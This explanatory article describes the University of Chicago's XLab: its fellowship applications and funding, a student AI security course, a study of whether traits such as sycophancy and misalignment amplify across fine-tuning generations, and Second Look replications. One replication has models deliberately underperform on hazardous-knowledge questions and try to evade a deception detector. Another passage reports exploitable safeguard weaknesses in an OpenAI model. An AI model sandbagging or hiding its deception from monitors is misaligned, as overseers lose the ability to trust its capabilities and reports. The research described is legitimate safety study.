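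Ávila had asked organizations to be clear about what they were looking for, and the 2026 call was clearer. A student with no record in the field could see that the odds were poor and avoid spending an evening on the application. XLab also asked people at foreign universities who had the right to work in the United States to say so, which should reduce the first kind of rejection on Rudolph's list.

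Ávila also complained that some organizations asked for two to four hours of work in the first round, when they would reject most people. Ávila wanted programs to start with a short form and ask for more time only from those who advanced. Someone in the thread suggested that the first form check whether applicants could legally take the job, had the minimum experience and understood the mission. XLab's application at first got longer, from an hour and a half in 2023 to as much as three hours in 2025. XLab has not published how many people apply, but if 300 people applied for 15 places and the form took two and a half hours, the rejected applicants would spend more than 700 hours on it in total. A five-minute check of work authorization at the start would save applicants who were not eligible from filling out the rest.

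There are arguments for a long application form. One commenter had heard from at least two organizations that it was useful to get several hundred people to think about AI safety for an hour. Another reported that hiring managers valued the effort as a sign that an applicant really wanted the place. Someone objected that even qualified, motivated people would need to apply to a dozen or more programs. That seems right, and a long form also favors students who don't have a job. The 2026 form partly dealt with the problem, since people who already had a research proposal could finish in about half an hour, but newcomers were the least likely to have one.

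By June 2024 Ávila had received about nine more rejections and three acceptances. Someone keen to work on AI safety could thus have many programs to try and still struggle to get in, though a single applicant's story cannot show that XLab chose badly. XLab's 2026 criteria made more room for people in that position and less for students who had not yet decided.

### Grants and the cost of a place

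In 2022, Open Philanthropy first supported the program with $207,000 over 18 months. It followed with grants of $285,000 in May 2023 and $301,800 in June 2024. In May 2025, according to Good Ventures, it recommended two grants totaling $380,800. The university's share was $244,728, which leaves about $136,000 for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers in the field. The grants from 2022 to 2025 total about $1.17 million. No grant for 2026 is known.

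Dividing the 2025 total by the number of fellows XLab planned to fund that year gives a rough cost per place of about $19,000 with 20 fellows, or about $38,000 with 10. These figures are too high if the money also paid for other work at XLab. They could also understate the full cost, because other funders may have contributed. The Future of Life Institute had included the summer fellowship in its 2023 grant.

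Stipends would account for at most half of the money. Twenty fellows living off campus in 2025 would have received a total of $190,000, and ten would have received $95,000. Staff are the other obvious expense. In mid-2026 the University of Chicago advertised for an XLab project associate to help run the fellowship and other programs, at $33 to $40 an hour for a 37.5-hour week, or roughly $64,000 to $78,000 a year before benefits. The associate would also look for promising students and connect them with fellowships and mentors, which might reach some of the diffident students Rudolph had worried about in 2022.

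It is unclear which summer each grant paid for. The 2025 award came about two months after applications closed and a month before the fellows arrived. XLab may have been promised the money earlier, or may have used some of it for the following year. If all of it went to the 15 to 20 places planned for 2026, it would come to about $19,000 to $25,000 per place. That summer was also more expensive to run. Twenty stipends came to $200,000, and computing credit would have added $80,000 if every fellow had a technical project, not counting any spending on housing, food or staff.

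The calls for 2023, 2025 and 2026 offered between 35 and 60 places in all. If 2024 was about the same size as 2023, the planned total for all four summers was between 45 and 80. The number of fellows who came may have been different.

Open Philanthropy's stated purpose shifted over the same period. It made the 2025 grants through a request for work that builds capacity to deal with transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. A year later XLab dropped biosecurity and climate change as separate subjects. Open Philanthropy's priorities may have influenced that choice, but this is a guess, and it would not explain why XLab kept nuclear security. XLab does depend on grants to pay its staff. The university advertised the associate's job as funded by XLab's grants and continuing "as long as funding allows".

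## Research and AI safety training by XLab's students

Holz told Physics Today in June 2026 that more than 100 students had taken part in the summer program since 2022. XLab seems to have planned only 45 to 80 places in total for the four summers from 2023. The first cohort may have been large, XLab may have admitted more fellows than it planned, or Holz may have counted students in other programs.

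### Projects from the summer fellowship

The magazine listed four subjects of past projects: deterring an Iran capable of building nuclear weapons, the climate effects of nuclear winter, testing wastewater to monitor pandemics, and situational awareness and deception in AI agents. (A model has situational awareness if it can identify what it is and what situation it is in, such as whether someone is testing it.) The magazine gave no names, titles or findings, so the list shows the range of the fellowship but not the quality of the work. Only one of the four subjects is about AI, and the wastewater project would not have fitted the 2026 call.

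More is public about a 2025 project by a student from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who studied subtle attacks on groups of AI agents in critical infrastructure. The multi-agent researcher Lewis Hammond advised the project, and the student presented it at XLab's research seminar. The student later joined MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, to work on the security of such systems. XLab would presumably like to see more careers like this one, but it wasn't the only program that supported the student. The student had finished the ARENA course a year before the XLab fellowship, and in 2025 also held an organizer fellowship from Open Philanthropy, the kind of support Rudolph had asked about in 2022.

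Rudolph's known role in the students' work is running the summer fellowship. He ran it in 2022 and announced it in 2023 and 2024. The 2025 announcement, *Call for applications XLab Summer Research Fellowship*, listed him as one of two contacts for questions. No public evidence connects him personally with the studies, teaching material or student group described below, though XLab supported some of them while he worked there.

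### The security team and its teaching guide

XLab also supports student research during the academic year. Zephaniah Roe, Jack Sanderson, Julian Huang and Piyush Garodia have published as the UChicago XLab AI Security Team. In one project, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues tested the safeguards of an openly available OpenAI model and found them impressively robust but with some exploitable weaknesses.

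With XLab's support, Roe and others also produced a free online course on attacks against AI systems and defenses against them. *Introducing the XLab AI Security Guide* describes a course in which each page explains a published paper in plain language, and many pages have a coding exercise where students reproduce the paper's main result on a small scale. The course starts with image classifiers, because later research builds on that work, and then covers language models. In one exercise, students study a defense that seems to work and find out why it fails. Roe and the others chose papers that were relevant to existential risk, useful for teaching, or both.

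They wrote it partly because some summer fellows had made slow progress for lack of technical skills, and many applicants had been turned down because they could not show that they knew the field's tools and ideas. That second problem was not on Rudolph's 2024 list of common reasons for early rejection, but it helps explain why XLab told applicants with technical projects in 2026 to complete ARENA or something similar first. Students without a university course in the subject can use the guide to prepare, though it assumes some knowledge of machine learning.

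### Training models on their predecessors' output

Three members of the security team went on to study a possible feedback loop. AI companies train models on text that earlier models wrote, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because they collected it from the internet. If a model flatters its users, a successor trained on its answers might learn to flatter them too, and the habit might grow with each generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether it does. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.)

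The paper is connected to XLab through Roe, Sanderson and Huang, three of its four lead authors. But it lists only the University of Chicago as their affiliation, and the only acknowledgment is to the AI company Thinking Machines, for research credits.

The researchers first gave a model an exaggerated trait by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, on a small set of examples that another model had written. They tried seven traits: misalignment, sycophancy, hopelessness, cynicism about human nature, superstitious optimism, pessimism about Nvidia's stock, and "bliss", a gushing mysticism. A misaligned model might, for example, advise someone to put an entire work bonus into one startup.

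The seeded model then answered questions about work, health and other personal dilemmas. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, without the trait, on those answers. They used the new model's answers to train another fresh copy, and so on. Because every generation started from the original model, the trait could pass from one generation to the next only through these answers.

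To measure it, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini grade each model's answers to 12 questions per trait, from 1 to 100. If *s*(*M*) is a model's score, the change by generation *j* is

Δ*ⱼ* = *s*(*Mⱼ*) − *s*(*M*seed).

They counted a trait as amplified if Δ*ⱼ* was at least 15 in any generation from the fourth onward. *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, a plain-language summary by some of the authors, describes this as a sustained increase, but the formula requires only one high score. Their finding of so little amplification is more convincing because the rule is looser.

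Traits rarely grew when models trained on chat answers, and the growth was hard to reproduce. A small Qwen model seeded with 24 examples of superstitious optimism became more superstitious when each generation trained on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, the trait had almost disappeared by the sixth generation. The researchers then repeated cases in which a trait had grown, running each ten times and changing only the random numbers used in sampling and training. Superstitious optimism grew in none of its ten reruns, and sycophancy grew in five of its ten. When the researchers also retrained the seeded model, the original growth never recurred.

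More data made traits steadier but not stronger. Bliss stayed at about the same level when each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, and in another set of runs it lasted at least 20 generations. Roe and colleagues consider this good news, because a new model would at worst show a trait about as strongly as the previous one. This is less reassuring if nobody notices a harmful trait in the first model, because its successors could inherit it in full.

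The researchers also tried training on free-form documents, which imitate the web pages models learn from. They tested bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia, and a trait grew in 12 of 270 trials. Because they were trying many combinations of settings, this rate of about 4 percent is not the chance that a trait would grow in a commercial model. In a larger Qwen model, bliss and misalignment grew when each generation trained on 30 documents, but held steady or faded with 50. Growth was somewhat easier to reproduce with documents than with chat answers.

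Direct preference optimization (DPO) was the exception. It trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better, and companies use similar methods to make models answer in ways people like. In the DPO experiments, the researchers started each generation from the previous one, not from a fresh copy of the original model, and trained it to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes until they could hardly get stronger. When the researchers started each generation from the original model instead, the growth almost vanished.

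So the growth depended on changes accumulating from one generation to the next. But accumulation wasn't enough by itself, because ordinary fine-tuning that also continued from the last generation did not have the same effect. The summary calls the DPO result "not too surprising", since the procedure rewards a model for moving away from the original. The result shows what could happen if users consistently preferred the newest model's habits, but the experiment did not test whether they do.

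Growth also tended to ruin a model's writing. The superstitious chat model eventually produced little except lucky emojis, which a developer would notice at once. The models trained with DPO wrote much shorter sentences, but their coherence scores mostly held up, so a developer could miss the change more easily. Starting afresh before each round of preference training would prevent most of the growth. The paper concedes that this is probably unrealistic, because a company would lose the improvements from earlier rounds.

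The experiments were small. They used two families of models, short exchanges and a noisy automatic grader, and each generation learned only from text that models had written. The researchers used extreme seed examples because they had seen no growth under more realistic conditions. They reasoned that if a trait rarely grows in an aggressive test, it is unlikely to grow in a milder one. That is reasonable for the strength of the trait, but it doesn't show what would happen with far more data. The researchers say they don't know whether their findings hold at the scale of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

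### Second Look

Roe had become frustrated while working with other people's research because some of it was so hard to reproduce. In *zroe1's Shortform*, Roe called a well-received AI safety paper "mostly false" and said its good-looking statistics depended on a very specific way of testing. Roe thought a junior researcher could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could check most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year.

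Roe declined to name the paper, so readers could not judge the accusation. One reader still said they would probably give at least $100,000 to an organization that did this work well. Another offered $500 for a single replication, half for a good-faith attempt and half only if the paper failed to replicate.

By the time Roe applied for funding, the tone had softened. In *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, Roe wrote that influential papers are rarely plainly wrong. More often, their claims are true in some sense but leave out part of the story. Roe compared looking for bad papers to looking for haunted houses, since people whose job is to find them will bring back convincing stories whether or not ghosts exist. By that reasoning, the second half of the $500 offer was a bad incentive.

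The case for replication is stronger in a young field, where a few early results can shape much of the later research. Authors have reasons to emphasize their successes, and Roe argued that few outsiders study a paper closely enough to find its limits. One reader accepted that some papers leave things out but asked for a case where early replication would have saved a lot of work. Roe cited a study by the nonprofit Redwood Research on training a model against adversarial examples. The example is awkward because Redwood's own researchers had already explained what was misleading about the original write-up.

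Another reader thought AI companies probably replicate useful safety methods when they adopt them. Roe doubted this and pointed out that private checks don't help researchers elsewhere. A third reader expected people to scrutinize any result once enough of them relied on it. Roe wanted to catch problems before then. That seems right, since other researchers may otherwise have spent years building on a mistake.

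XLab ran the first Second Look Fellowship in summer 2026, alongside the older fellowship. Roe founded Second Look and helped supervise the fellows. Fellows build an experiment from scratch as the paper describes it and compare their results with the paper's. They can then try other models, run statistical tests and check whether the authors made a fair comparison with simpler methods. If something doesn't work, they contact the authors, and Second Look promises to attach the authors' comments when the two sides can't agree.

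Roe planned to choose papers by their influence, how much research depends on them, how recent they are, how hard they would be to replicate and how likely they seem to fail. Considering likely failure is a sensible use of limited time, but it means that any failure rate Second Look publishes will not be the rate for AI safety research as a whole.

One team replicated part of a 2025 study by the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey. Lindsey had told Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The word left a stronger trace in the models' internal activity when they were told to think about it. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, which Roe supervised with Yixiong Hao, reports the same effect in 14 openly available models, from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters.

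To find a pattern for a word, the fellows recorded each model's internal activity when they asked it about that word and subtracted the average for other words. They then looked for the pattern while the model copied the sentence. The effect showed no clear trend with model size. Because even tiny models had it, the fellows suspected a simple mechanism that marks some text as worth attention, and doubted that the models were reflecting on their own thoughts. They had not examined the mechanism directly.

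The fellows also tested whether models could use this control over their internal states to defeat a monitor. They told two Qwen models to deliberately do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 74 to 22 percent. A detector trained to recognize deception from internal activity worked about as well when the fellows told the models to hide the signs. The write-up concludes that current open models "cannot weaponize" this control, which is too strong a claim for an experiment with two models, one kind of detector and three instructions.

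An outside researcher tested another part of Lindsey's work and got a different result. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no sign of introspection in a large Meta model under a strict test, and suggests that Anthropic's training may be responsible for the effect in Claude. Other researchers had found weak signs of introspection in open models with a more lenient measure. The two replications are compatible, since a model could respond to an instruction to think about a word without being able to report on its own internal states.

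Another team studied *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). The paper is about why tiny changes to an input can make a neural network give the wrong answer. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, which an attacker can use to push the network toward a wrong answer. If this is correct, a network should become easier to fool as it packs more features into each dimension.

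The fellows tested this in a toy classifier. The table gives the percentage of inputs that a five-dimensional version still classified correctly under attack.

| Features per dimension | Paper by Stevinson and colleagues | Their released code | Second Look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 87.2 | 97.0 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 59.0 | 66.4 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 33.5 | 36.7 | 30.1 |

The overall pattern holds in every column, but the figures for two features per dimension differ widely. The fellows attributed their lower figures to a more thorough search for successful attacks, which the paper specified but the released code left out. Anyone who had only rerun the code would have concluded that a little crowding did no harm. By building the experiment from scratch, the fellows found the discrepancy and got a cleaner version of the result that Stevinson and colleagues had predicted.

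They also reproduced the paper's two other main claims for the toy classifier. The most effective attacks followed the directions the theory predicts from the overlap, and attacks carried over better between separately trained networks whose features were arranged similarly. These experiments did not test whether the explanation holds for a large commercial model.

Second Look next planned a fall pilot in which a part-time undergraduate would rerun its completed replications whenever a company released a new model, at up to about $5,000 per paper. Newer models may have been trained on the original papers and may recognize the test, which could change how they behave. Over the summer, writing up a replication had sometimes taken longer than the engineering, so Roe's first estimate of 10 to 25 hours per paper was probably too low.

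### The undergraduate AI safety group

Jo Jiao, a mathematics and philosophy student, helped start XLab's undergraduate AI safety group. According to Physics Today, the group hosts speakers, runs research and strategy groups, and offers its own fellowship in AI governance, security and safety. Jiao worries about people misusing AI and about a superintelligent system "conspiring against humans". She described university students as the start of the talent pipeline and said the group tries to help them steer their careers toward making AI safe.

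Students at Chicago had been meeting about AI safety since at least 2022. In *Salad days*, Roe recalls an alignment group that began when a student at an effective altruism dinner asked who wanted to come to its first meeting. Six or seven people met in dormitory stairwells, where they could write on the concrete walls with chalk. They had no money or mentors and could not book rooms because the university had not registered the group. It is unclear how this group relates to the one that Jiao helped start.

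The story supports Rudolph's argument for broad student clubs, since a club for effective altruism brought together people who then formed a group for a single cause. But Roe also thinks high pay and comfortable events make a movement less likely to select people who would make sacrifices for it, which complicates Rudolph's case for paying organizers. Some readers doubted that 2022 had been so austere and recalled complaints at the time about the money coming from FTX. Roe replied that the post described only one student's experience, and that the money had not yet fully reached college campuses.
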